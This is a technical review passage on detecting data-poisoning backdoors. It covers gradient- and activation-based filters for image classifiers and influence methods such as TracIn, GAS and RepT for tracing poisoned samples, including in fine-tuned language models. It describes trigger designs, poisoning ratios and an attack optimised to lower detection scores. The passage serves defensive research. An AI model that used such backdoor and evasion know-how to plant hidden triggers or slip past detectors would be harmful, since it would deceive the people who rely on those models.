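Yang and colleagues use a similar design in a more recent method. They subtract from each sample's activations the closest match they can build from clean reference images. They then fit a two-component Gaussian mixture to what remains and score samples by their projection on the direction that separates the components. They flag samples in a class only if the shift in that class is far larger than in a typical class. On three unpoisoned image datasets, no class met this condition, so the method removed no images.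 When they skipped this check on poisoned datasets, the average share of clean images flagged rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. They explain that the method fits the direction to the same samples it then scores, so it can pick up accidental structure in a clean class.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the direction is necessary. When they scored CIFAR-10 samples by the size of the remainder alone, average sensitivity fell from 99.7% to 70.2%. On two datasets with more classes, it fell below 26%. This supports looking for a shared direction instead of large individual deviations, although the test used activations, not input gradients.

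Activation Clustering sometimes flags clean data as poisoned. Tamang trained five networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. The method flagged no images for three of the networks, but flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of all images for the other two. Tamang could not explain the difference. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also reports high false positive rates on clean datasets for models that write code.

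### What Theorem 5.1 guarantees

Chan and Ong say that their filter has proven guarantees, and they base this on their Theorem 5.1. Let N be the number of images in the target class and n the number of entries in a gradient, with ε, μ and the noise variance η as in the signal-plus-noise model. For any tolerance t between 0 and 1, the theorem states that the number of misclassified images is at most

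c₂ N t (1/‖μ‖ + η/(ε‖μ‖³))

with a probability of at least

1 − 2n exp(−c₁ N t² λ/(1 + λ)), where λ = ε‖μ‖² + η

The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on the data, and the theorem does not give their values. A smaller t lowers the limit on errors but also lowers the probability that the limit holds.

The proof first uses a concentration inequality to bound how far the sample version of Σ is likely to be from the true Σ. The Davis–Kahan theorem then converts this into a bound on the difference between their top eigenvectors. Because every gradient has length 1, replacing the true eigenvector with the estimated one changes each projection by at most that difference. Finally, the proof adds up these changes over all the images, divides by ‖μ‖ and treats the result as a bound on the number of errors.

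The last step ignores the main source of error, which is the noise in each image's projection. On the true direction, clean projections average 0 and poisoned ones average ‖μ‖, but a poisoned image with an unusually low projection would fall on the wrong side of the cutoff even if the defender knew μ exactly. The proof bounds only the errors from estimating μ. It also assumes that an error requires a projection to shift by the full distance between the two averages, when a projection already near the cutoff can cross it after a tiny shift.

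If noise were as even as the model assumes, the omission would hardly matter. Clean projections would have a standard deviation of about 0.018. Poisoned projections average about 0.35 for the overlay on Frog and Ship, so a cutoff halfway between the groups would be more than nine standard deviations from either group's mean, and the test would make almost no mistakes. In the experiment, it missed 20 of the 500 poisoned ships and flagged about 20 of the 5,000 clean frogs. Real gradients must therefore vary much more along the extracted direction than the model assumes, and the theorem does not cover this variation.

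Chan and Ong also argue that errors become rare as ‖μ‖ goes to infinity, but the theorem requires gradients of length 1. In the model, μ is the average gradient of the poisoned images, and an average of vectors of length 1 cannot be longer than 1, so the factor 1/‖μ‖ is never below 1.

The size of the bound is also a problem. Chan and Ong do not calculate it for their experiments, so the figures here come from an independent calculation using their formula, for the Ship-to-Frog attack with N = 5,500, n = 3,072, ε = 1/11 and η = 1/3,072. Both constants are set to 1, which favours the theorem because the proof contains a factor of about 1.6 that belongs in c₂.

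| Length of μ | Smallest t with a probability above zero | Limit on errors at that t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 2,960 |
| 1 (the maximum) | 0.14 | 760 |

For a 95% probability at a length of 0.5, the limit rises to about 3,430 errors. A defender who flags nothing makes only 500 errors, one for each poisoned ship. The limit would fall below the number of poisoned images only if the class had about 190,000 images at the same poison ratio. The theorem shows that the estimate of μ improves as a class grows, but it provides no useful guarantee at the size of CIFAR-10, so the evidence that the filter works is experimental.

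*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves an upper bound on the share of poisoned samples that its test misses, and the share missed in experiments was below that bound. However, Granziol's *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves that an attack can remain effective while its signal vanishes. This proof concerns second derivatives with respect to the input, in a simplified mathematical model of wide networks, so it does not apply directly to Theorem 5.1. But it is a reason to doubt that every effective backdoor must produce a large ‖μ‖.

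### One target class and one base class

The search for the two classes assumes there is exactly one of each. It returns only the class with the largest distance, so it would miss a second target class. A second target would also raise the mean of the other distances, making the first one stand out less. If every class were a target, there would be no clean classes to compare against.

A test that uses a single base-class label could miss many poisoned samples if the attack has several base classes. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to images from all nine other classes and labels them Frog. Removing the trigger from a poisoned truck would change the network's prediction back to Truck, so Ship would be the wrong label to test it with. In the one-pixel experiment on Frog and Ship, using any eligible label other than Ship cut the average projection by at least 73%. Testing only with the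 Ship label could therefore catch the poisoned ships but miss many of the trucks. Clean-label attacks are a further difficulty because they have no separate base class.

Chan and Ong did not test any of these attacks. Activation Clustering forms its clusters without a base class, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues report 99.9% accuracy when poisoned digits from three classes shared one target label. Yang and colleagues' method also works without a base class. It detected four kinds of clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, but it assumes a single target class.

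## Comparing gradients at the inner layers of a network

Chan and Ong's test works best when the attack has a single base class and every trigger changes the same pixels in the same way. Yuan and colleagues avoid relying on either condition by comparing gradients inside the network. Their method, AGPD (Activation Gradient based Poisoned Detection), measures how much each training sample's activation gradient differs in direction from that of a sample known to be clean.

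### A dispersion score for each class

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and picks an inner layer. Let f(x) be the network's score for the label of image x, before the conversion to probabilities, and let a(p) be the list of channel activations at position p in that layer. The activation gradient averages the derivative over all P positions:

g(x) = (1/P) Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂a(p)

Differentiating a single score instead of the loss avoids noise from the other classes' probabilities, which probably affected Chan and Ong's test with target-class labels.

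For each class, the defender takes one clean image x₀ as a reference and computes the angle θ₀(x) between g(x) and g(x₀) for every image x with that label. The image with the largest angle, x\*, becomes a second reference, from which the defender measures a second set of angles θ\*(x). With n images in the class, the dispersion score is

ρ = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (cos θ₀(xᵢ) − cos θ\*(xᵢ))² ]

The score is 0 if all the gradients point the same way. Yuan and colleagues note that it reaches its maximum of 2 if x\* and x₀ point in opposite directions and every other gradient points the same way as one of them.

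Suppose the clean images of a target class have a cosine of 0.95 with x₀ and 0.30 with x\*, and the poisoned images have the reverse. Every image then contributes a difference of 0.65, so ρ is 0.65 whatever the poison ratio. A single poisoned image could serve as x\* and raise ρ to this value, which helps when poison is rare, but a single mislabelled image could do the same in a clean class.

### Choosing the layer and the target class

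To find classes with unusually high scores, the defender computes a robust Z-score for each class k:

zₖ = (ρₖ − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is taken over all class scores, and the MAD is the median distance of those scores from it. One extreme class hardly affects either number. With a median of 0.15 and a MAD of 0.02, a target class that scores 0.65 has a Z-score of about 17.

The defender repeats this at every layer and keeps the layer with the largest Z-score. Any class with a Z-score of at least e² (about 7.4) at that layer counts as a target class. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target class's Z-score ranged from 8.4 to 37.5.

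If no class reaches the threshold, Yuan and colleagues instead select every class with ρ above a fixed cutoff of 0.3. They need this fallback for attacks on many classes at once, but an unpoisoned dataset should also have no class above the threshold, so the fallback would apply there too and a naturally varied class could lose clean images. They report no false positive rate for unpoisoned data.

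### Removing samples in rounds

Within a selected class, each image gets a closeness score:

s(x) = (1 − cos θ\*(x)) / [(1 − cos θ\*(x)) + (1 − cos θ₀(x))]

It is 1 for an image whose gradient points the same way as the clean reference's and 0 for the farthest image. The defender then works in rounds:

1. Find the farthest image x\* among those that remain.
2. Compute s for each remaining image.
3. Remove every image with s below 0.05.

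An image scores below 0.05 when its cosine distance to x\* (1 minus the cosine) is less than one nineteenth of its cosine distance to x₀. Each round therefore removes x\* and a tight group of images around it. In the paper's algorithm listing, the step that finds x\* runs only once, before the first round. If this were followed literally, the scores would never change after that and the loop would not end, but the main text describes recomputing the angles in every round.

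The rounds continue until the class is empty, and the defender decides afterwards where they should have stopped. After each round, AGPD compares the distribution of closeness scores with the previous round's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. While poisoned images are leaving, the distribution changes a lot. It then settles, and changes again once clean images start to serve as x\*. To find the quiet stretch, AGPD takes every window of ten consecutive rounds, computes

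S = (mean divergence) + 5 × (standard deviation of the divergence)

and picks the window with the smallest S. It flags everything removed before the middle of that window.

This rule can be sensitive to the length of the window. Against SIG, an attack that adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images, windows of four to ten rounds gave a false positive rate of 0.04%. A window of 12 rounds gave 3.83%, which is about 1,800 clean images wrongly flagged, and the target class contained only 2,500 clean images. The default window is at the edge of the range that works for this attack.

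### Patterns of open and closed neurons

Yuan and colleagues reason that poisoned and clean images look very different, but a backdoored network maps them to similar activations so that both receive the target label. The two groups must therefore move in different directions through the network, and the activation gradient reflects each group's direction.

The chain rule gives a more specific reason, which they do not state. In a ReLU network, the gradient at layer l is a product of matrices:

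g = Wₗ₊₁ᵀ Dₗ₊₁ ⋯ Wₖᵀ Dₖ v

Here the W's are the weights of the later layers up to the last hidden layer k, and v holds the final weights for the labelled class. Each D is a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, with 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. The weights are the same for every image in the class, so only the D's can differ. Two images that turn on the same later neurons have identical gradients, no matter how much their activations differ. AGPD therefore compares which later neurons are on, and neurons that strongly affect the class score count for more. Convolutions, skip connections and batch normalisation with fixed averages change the matrices but not this conclusion.

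The three-neuron classifier illustrates the effect if we treat its 101 inputs as the activations of an inner layer. Opening the poison neuron raises the gradient at x₁ from 0 to 0.2 and leaves the other entries at 0.01, which rotates the gradient by 63 degrees. Making the trigger ten times stronger would not rotate it further, because the neuron is already open.

This also suggests which layers should be useful. The layer must come before the poison neurons, because the gradient depends only on later neurons. After the last ReLU, no D remains, so every image in the class has the same gradient. In very early layers, ordinary differences between images switch many later neurons on and off, which can hide the trigger's effect. Yuan and colleagues found the highest Z-scores in the later intermediate layers, as this reasoning predicts.

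A trigger that differs from image to image has no fixed position in the input gradient. The activation gradients are still similar across these images, however, if all versions of the trigger activate the same later neurons.

Because the score depends on a single image, x\*, a few unusual images can make a clean class look poisoned. In the three-neuron classifier, noise activates the poison neuron for about one clean input in 740, so a clean class of 5,000 images would contain about seven with exactly the gradient of a poisoned sample. One of them would serve as x\*, and the clean class would score as high as the target class. A variant of AGPD averages the score over the 200 farthest images, which in this example would cut the clean class's score from 0.55 to about 0.02 and leave the target class's score unchanged.

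### Results for one target class and for all ten

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten clean images per class. They poisoned 10% of the dataset, or 5% for the two clean-label attacks, SIG and CTRL. In the two all-to-all attacks, the trigger shifts an image from its own class to the next one, so every class is a target. The network was PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18.

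| Attack | Trigger | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 90.06% | 0.03% |
| Blended | Fixed overlay | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| LF | Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 99.80% | 0.07% |
| SIG | Stripes, clean-label | 100% | 0.04% |
| CTRL | Varies by image, clean-label | 99.76% | 0.01% |
| SSBA | Hidden watermark, varies by image | 99.62% | 0.04% |
| WaNet | Warping | 97.80% | 0.31% |
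| Input-Aware | Generated for each image | 88.25% | 1.13% |
| TaCT | Works only on chosen source classes | 100% | 0.07% |
| Adap-Blend | Overlay with parts masked | 89.32% | 0.33% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | Fixed patch | 97.32% | 0.02% |
| SSBA, all-to-all | Hidden watermark | 98.06% | 0.02% |
| Average | | 96.66% | 0.17% |

The highest average sensitivity among the eight other detectors tested was 76.8%, with a false positive rate of 32%. AGPD also handled most triggers that vary between images. It was weakest on Input-Aware, where it missed nearly 600 of the 5,000 poisoned images. Input-Aware and WaNet are stronger than the poisoning attacks in the usual threat model because their attacker also controls training.

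The false positive rates look lower than they would by Chan and Ong's measure because they are percentages of all the clean images in the dataset, not just those in the target class. The average of 0.17% is about 77 of 45,000 clean images. If all 77 were in one 5,000-image class, they would make up 1.5% of it. For Input-Aware, the same calculation gives about 10%.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, sensitivity averaged 99.92% over eight attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.14%. This setting is unusually easy in one respect, because 10% of the whole dataset is relabelled as a single class. Poisoned images outnumber clean ones in that class by about 20 to 1, so the dataset's owner could find the target class just by counting labels.

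With only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 250 images, AGPD's sensitivity was still around 90% for most attacks. Activation Clustering and SCAn, another detector based on activations, detected almost none of the poisoned images. AGPD should depend less on the amount of poison than methods that need a sizeable cluster, because one distant image is enough to raise its dispersion score.

The network's design affected false positives more than sensitivity. With VGG19, an older network without skip connections, average sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was 96.46%, but the false positive rate rose to 1.87%. For the Adap-Blend attack, the method wrongly flagged 8.17% of clean images, or about 3,700.

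### Attacks with several target classes

In five further attacks on CIFAR-10, images from five classes carried triggers, and each of those classes had its own target among the other five. Four of the attacks each used a single trigger for all five classes, and AGPD's sensitivity was between 98.48% and 99.20%. The fifth used a different trigger for each pair of classes, and sensitivity fell to 92.02%. The average false positive rate was 0.06%.

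The Z-score alone could not have found these targets if scores were fairly uniform within each of the two groups of classes. Suppose the five clean classes score 0.15 and the five targets 0.65. The median is then 0.40, every class is 0.25 away from it, and each target has a Z-score of only 0.67. The fixed threshold of 0.3 probably identified the targets, as Yuan and colleagues say it does for all-to-all attacks. Good results on such attacks therefore depend on this threshold, which they set using CIFAR-10 and which may not suit other data.

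Each target class in these attacks had only one trigger. If a class had several, removing samples in rounds could in principle eliminate each trigger's group in turn. In a related experiment that supports this, the attacker also put 1,000 mislabelled images without triggers into the target class. AGPD tended to pick mislabelled images as x\* in early rounds and poisoned ones in later rounds. It caught all the poisoned images, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. The experiment did not test spreading the mislabelled images over every class, which could raise all the dispersion scores and hide the target.

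### Activations against activation gradients

Yuan and colleagues measured how well each of the two kinds of signal separates poisoned from clean samples in the target class. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the samples in each group lie close together and far from the other group. The table gives the best score over all convolutional layers.

| Attack | Activations | Activation gradients |
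|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.529 | 0.664 |
| Blended | 0.485 | 0.696 |
| LF | 0.472 | 0.610 |
| SSBA | 0.497 | 0.623 |
| WaNet | 0.544 | 0.605 |
| Input-Aware | 0.457 | 0.466 |
| TaCT | 0.379 | 0.515 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.403 | 0.491 |

Gradients separated the groups better in all eight attacks, but by only 0.009 for Input-Aware, the attack AGPD detected worst. Computing these scores requires knowing which samples are poisoned, both to form the groups and to pick the best layer, so a defender might not achieve them.

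AGPD's lead over activation-based detectors may also come from searching every layer, whereas many of those detectors look only at the last features before the classifier. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li found in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* that the last feature layer is not always the best place to look. In a traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor, poisoned and clean activations were similar in that layer but differed more in earlier ones. The difference tended to be largest in the second half of the network, where clean images had already moved towards the target class but the trigger had not yet taken full effect.

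Jebreel and colleagues built a detector that checks inputs to a deployed model, using activations from three layers chosen with the help of clean samples. Its average sensitivity over six attacks was 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on traffic signs, with false positive rates of 1.3% and 5.9%. Activations from the right layers can therefore work very well. Running AGPD's procedure on activations would show how much the gradients add, but Yuan and colleagues do not report that experiment.

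### Clean samples and computing time

AGPD needs at least one clean sample per class. With only one, its sensitivity stayed above 90% for many attacks, and more samples reduced false positives. The choice of samples had some effect for BadNets, where sensitivity averaged 93.2% over 30 random draws, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Excluding the time to train the network, a run on CIFAR-10 took five minutes on one graphics card, compared with one minute for Activation Clustering and just under two for spectral signatures. Scanning all the layers adds relatively little time, because one backward pass per image produces the gradients for every layer.

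### An independent test

Yang and colleagues included AGPD as a baseline in their 2026 comparison, mostly with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They used ResNet-18 and 30 clean samples per class, and averaged the results over ten runs. AGPD performed much worse than in its original paper.

| Dataset | Average sensitivity | Average false positive rate | Attacks with sensitivity below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
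| CIFAR-10 | 71.2% | 4.1% | 3 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 0.2% | 5 of 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.9% | 15.8% | 3 of 9 |

In every attack, sensitivity was either below 2% or at least 70%, and in the second group it was usually above 90%. This suggests that AGPD usually fails by selecting the wrong class or none at all, and that the removal step works well once AGPD has selected the right class. The false positives fit this explanation. In four of the Tiny ImageNet attacks, AGPD flagged between 33% and 37% of all clean images, which is only possible if it selected dozens of clean classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so there are many more chances for one unusual image to raise a clean class's score.

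On CIFAR-10, the original results held up for attacks that change labels, with an average sensitivity of 94% over eight of them and almost no false positives. AGPD completely missed three attacks, all of them clean-label. It caught every poisoned image in a fourth clean-label attack, SIG, but with a false positive rate of 11.6%, compared with 0.04% in the original paper. In the new test, 10% of the target class was poisoned instead of half. A low poisoning ratio can't explain every failure, though, because one of the three attacks that AGPD missed had poisoned half of the class.

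Clean-label samples are probably harder to detect because they belong to the target class. They activate many of the same neurons as other images in the class, so the trigger changes the direction of their gradients less. An experiment by Yuan and colleagues is consistent with this. When they blended an overlay into correctly labelled target images at 30% opacity, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, but the target's Z-score was only 3.4 and AGPD detected none of the poisoned images. Averaging over the 200 farthest images raised the Z-score to 8.5 and sensitivity to 99.96%.

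The same change worked less well at 20% opacity, where the attack succeeded about half the time. Sensitivity rose from 0% to 99.5%, but AGPD also removed 11% of the clean images. The target class contained fewer clean images than that, so AGPD must have removed some from other classes.

Weak backdoors are a problem for other detectors too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, measured the trigger-activated change in the two neurons that responded most. Across several attacks, detectors and poison ratios, its correlation with detection performance was 0.71. They therefore trained the detection network with a method that keeps the loss low even after small, harmful changes to the weights, which made the backdoor neurons respond more strongly to the trigger. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this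 training and rescaled features together raised the average sensitivity of spectral signatures by 24 percentage points. All five detectors they tested rely on activations, so it is still unknown whether stronger backdoor neurons would also help AGPD. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, average sensitivity stayed below 60% even with the new training, but the attacks succeeded only 31.8% of the time.

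## Tracing a wrong prediction to training samples with similar parameter gradients

Defenders can use tests on input and activation gradients to search a dataset without knowing what the backdoor does. If they have already seen the model do something suspicious, such as classify a ship with an odd dot as a frog, they can look for the training samples that pushed the weights towards that answer. Parameter gradients can help because they describe how each sample changes the weights.

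### What one training step does to a prediction

Let gᵢ be the parameter gradient of training sample i, and gₜ the parameter gradient of the suspicious input t. The defender computes gₜ with the label the model predicted (Frog), not the true one, so a lower loss on t means more confidence in the wrong answer. A training step on sample i with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηgᵢ. For a small step, the approximation that Zhan and colleagues applied to clean fine-tuning gives the change in the loss on t:

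Lₜ(θ − ηgᵢ) − Lₜ(θ) ≈ −η gₜ · gᵢ

For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a dot product of 0.5, the loss on t falls by about 0.05. If the dot product is negative, the step made the wrong answer less likely.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines a score called TracIn as the sum of η gₜ · gᵢ over all the steps that used sample i, with each term divided by the batch size when a step uses several samples. On a small digit classifier, the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step, measured on 100 test images, had a correlation of 0.978.

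The full sum requires the weights at every step, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints θₖ:

TracInCP(i, t) = Σₖ ηₖ gₜ(θₖ) · gᵢ(θₖ)

The choice of checkpoints affects the estimate. In the digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum more closely than the last checkpoint did, because the loss had flattened by the end and the gradients were small. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

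Checkpoints have the advantage of scoring every sample at the same moments in training, whereas the full sum depends on when training used each sample. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier twice, swapping only the order of two images of the digit 1. One of those images received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Their method compares the gradient dot products of batches that include a sample with those of batches that don't, and measures how easily a statistical test could tell the two sets apart.

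An older approach, the influence function, estimates what would happen if the owner removed sample i and retrained. At the end of training, the average gradient over all n samples is ideally zero. Removing sample i leaves a gradient of −gᵢ/n, and the weights have to shift by H⁻¹gᵢ/n to cancel it, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The loss on t then changes by

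(1/n) gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

For ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, H would have about 120 trillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. Garima and colleagues also point out that removing one of several near-identical samples may change nothing even if the group has a large effect. This is a serious weakness when 500 poisoned ship images all carry the same dot.

The three-neuron classifier shows why a triggered input and a poisoned sample should have similar parameter gradients. Both turn on the poison neuron, which receives a value of 6 and has an outgoing weight of 20. The gradient of its incoming weight is 6 × 20 = 120 times the error at the score, and the gradient of its constant is 20 times that error. On an average clean input, the neuron is off, so both gradients are zero.

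### Why raw dot products miss poisoned samples

Garima and colleagues tested their method by changing the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss, which depends only on the length of its gradient. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two earlier methods. Mislabelled images rank high because they are hard to fit, which makes their losses and gradients large. But poisoned samples can rank low, since they are easy to fit once the network has learned the trigger.

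Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, demonstrated the problem with an experiment designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell CIFAR-10 frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 clean images and 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane. Networks trained without the 150 zeros misclassified new zeros about half the time, so those samples clearly caused the behaviour. Yet neither TracIn nor influence functions consistently placed the training zeros among the five most influential samples.

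The zeros' losses were generally several orders of magnitude smaller than the clean images' losses. A small loss means a small output error and therefore a small parameter gradient, as in fine-tuning on clean data that the network already fits. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that a lower loss always means a smaller output error for a network with a single output and a standard loss.

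A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose the suspicious input has the gradient (0.03, 0.04). One training sample is a poisoned ship that the model fits well, and another is a real frog that it gets badly wrong.

| Training sample | Gradient | Length | Dot product with gₜ | Cosine similarity to gₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned ship | (0.04, 0.03) | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.96 |
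| Misclassified frog | (4, −2) | 4.47 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The dot product scores the frog about 17 times higher, although its gradient is nearly perpendicular to gₜ. Dividing by the gradients' lengths reverses the order.

### Renormalized influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd replace each dot product in the checkpoint sum with a cosine similarity. Leaving out the constant batch size, the new score is

GAS(i, t) = Σₖ ηₖ cos(gᵢ(θₖ), gₜ(θₖ))

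GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. Dividing by the length of gₜ stops a checkpoint with an unusually long gₜ from dominating the sum, without changing the ranking at any single checkpoint. In the frog-and-airplane experiment, normalising increased the area under the precision–recall curve up to 25-fold. That area is 1 when every poisoned sample ranks above every clean one and, in this experiment, about 0.015 for a random ranking.

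A second version, GAS-L, normalises each layer's gradient separately. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so comparing whole gradients could miss a match in the other layers.

They tested both versions on four published attacks. Two were backdoors triggered by a noise burst or a small image pattern. The other two had no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one specific, unaltered input. Starting from one known target, the defence removed the most influential samples, retrained the model and repeated this until the prediction changed. The table gives the results for GAS.

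| Attack | Poisoned share of training data | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text, single target | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Image, single target | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The procedure stops only when the attack fails on the chosen target, so its effect is better measured on other triggered inputs. Starting from one wrong prediction, it reduced the attack success rate on these inputs from 100% to 4.7% for speech, and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images (6.7% with GAS-L).

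The defender doesn't have to know in advance which prediction is wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd score every training sample for each suspect input, measure how far each score lies from the median, and look for inputs with an unusual number of extreme scores. This method identified the targets of both backdoors and the text attack almost perfectly. It can work only if the defender examines an input that contains the trigger, so it can't help a defender who has only clean test images.

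The method also relies on poisoned samples being rare. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that it may fail when poisoned samples make up around 10% of the data, because they are too common to be outliers. The Ship-to-Frog attack is close to that limit, since Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend comparing samples within one label and 9% of the Frog class is poisoned.

Attackers can also try to make poisoned samples look less influential. When Hammoudeh and Lowd optimised the single-target image attack to lower its GAS scores, the area under the precision–recall curve fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The attacker had to approximate the scores because their exact values depend on a training run that has not yet happened.

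### Tests that need no suspicious prediction

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) looks for samples whose gradients have few close neighbours. It finds that, in attacks on a chosen target, the gradients of effective poisoned samples move away from those of their own class and towards the target's gradient early in training. These gradients also become very different from one another. The paper's method, EPIC, groups gradients with k-medoids, which picks representative samples and assigns every other sample to the nearest one. Isolated samples end up in very small groups, and EPIC drops them during training, before the model learns the attack.

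Training samples can have gradients that are each somewhat similar to the target's but much less similar to one another. If each gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's and their remaining parts are unrelated, the cosine between any two of them is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A defender who knows the target could still find these samples one by one, but a search for a common direction would have a much weaker signal.

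The poisoned samples of a backdoor with a fixed trigger should instead have similar gradients, as Chan and Ong's test on input gradients assumes. They would then form their own group, and a filter for isolated samples could keep them all. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* agrees with Hammoudeh and Lowd about loss. It found that dropping the samples with the highest loss or lowest confidence removed more clean data and did not eliminate the effective poisoned samples.

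*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) compares the size and direction of gradients and reports that poisoned samples differ in both, with larger gradients that point elsewhere. Its defence doesn't flag anything. It trains with DP-SGD, an algorithm developed for privacy, which shortens any per-sample gradient longer than a limit C and adds random noise to the update:

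gᵢ ← gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

This limits how far one sample can move the weights in a step. Against an attack that used several poisoned samples to hit one target, it forced the attacker to add more. It was relatively ineffective against a strong attack on overall accuracy, though the paper calls that attack unrealistic.

Larger gradients may be compatible with the low-loss penalty, because the attacks differ and the stage of training can differ too. A poisoned sample can have a large gradient before the network has learned the trigger and a tiny one afterwards. Shortening has no effect on gradients that are already below C. It also leaves directions unchanged, so hundreds of poisoned samples whose gradients point the same way can still create a backdoor together.

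### Poisoned instructions in language models

Language models seem well suited to this approach, because a user who receives a strange answer has the prompt that produced it. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on instructions with one, three or five triggers. For each triggered prompt, they checked whether the top-ranked training sample had the same trigger. With Llama 2, plain dot products of gradients were right 72% of the time for one trigger, 33% for three and 43% for five. DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function, was right 73%, 52% and 26% of the time. Comparing the model's hidden states, without using gradients, was right every time.

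Low rank would explain why the Hessian H adds so little to influence functions. These methods add a small constant λ to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. If H has low rank, as expected in fine-tuned language models, the inverse is close to I/λ, and the influence function reduces to a rescaled dot product of gradients.

Their more basic objection is that changes in weights may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. But this is weak evidence against gradient similarity, because two weight changes of the same length can point in different directions.

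In a harder test, the same team (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Where Did It Go Wrong?*) took 5,000 instructions, added the token "TY" to the start of 5% of them and changed the sentiment of their responses. The table shows how many of the 100 top-ranked samples were poisoned. A random ranking would give 5%.

| Method | Llama 2, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
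| Influence function | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| TracIn | 6.5% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| TracIn with layer normalisation | 8.2% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| LESS | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| RepT | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

LESS already uses cosine similarity, so the low-loss penalty can't be the whole explanation. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that poisoned and clean samples were too similar in this dataset. When the poisoned samples were harmful instructions instead, 43% to 56% of LESS's top 100 were correct. They did not test GAS, which had found nearly all the poisoned samples in the text attack on a much smaller model, a 125-million-parameter sentiment classifier.

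RepT, the paper's own method, joins the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to the activation gradient at the first token of the response, and compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. Using only the first response token avoids averaging the gradient over the whole response, which could dilute the trigger's effect. But all the poisoned prompts shared an unusual token with the test prompt, so a high score may partly reflect that resemblance and doesn't prove that a sample caused the behaviour.

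RepT also takes less time to run. The table gives running times in hours for the harmful-instruction task. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights fixed.

| Method | 7 billion, LoRA | 70 billion, LoRA | 7 billion, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 20.1 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| DataInf | 10.3 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
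| TracIn with layer normalisation | 0.5 | 5.1 | Out of memory |
| LESS | 0.6 | 4.8 | 140 |
| RepT | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

When all weights are trainable, each gradient stored for TracIn takes 25 gigabytes. LESS compresses each gradient to 32 kilobytes but still has to compute it first.

Two other studies report more success with influence functions, although neither relies on them alone. In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, Jiawei Li (2025) poisoned 1,000 of 50,000 examples by replacing people's names with "James Bond" and setting the sentiment label to positive. Li's method computes influence twice, the second time after adding words that reverse the text's sentiment. This reversal should change most clean examples from helping a prediction to hurting it, so the method flags examples whose influence is strong and does not change sign. Scoring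 all 50,000 examples for a small T5 model took under two hours on one A100 graphics card.

Only 23 of the 653 flagged examples were poisoned, and random selection would have found about 13. Li reports that removing the 653 and retraining brought the affected tasks back to roughly their clean results. The recovery is hard to attribute to detection, because 977 poisoned examples were still in the data. The attack was also weak, raising the share of positive answers over all tasks only from 62.1% to 64.4%. Li does not report removing 653 random examples for comparison.

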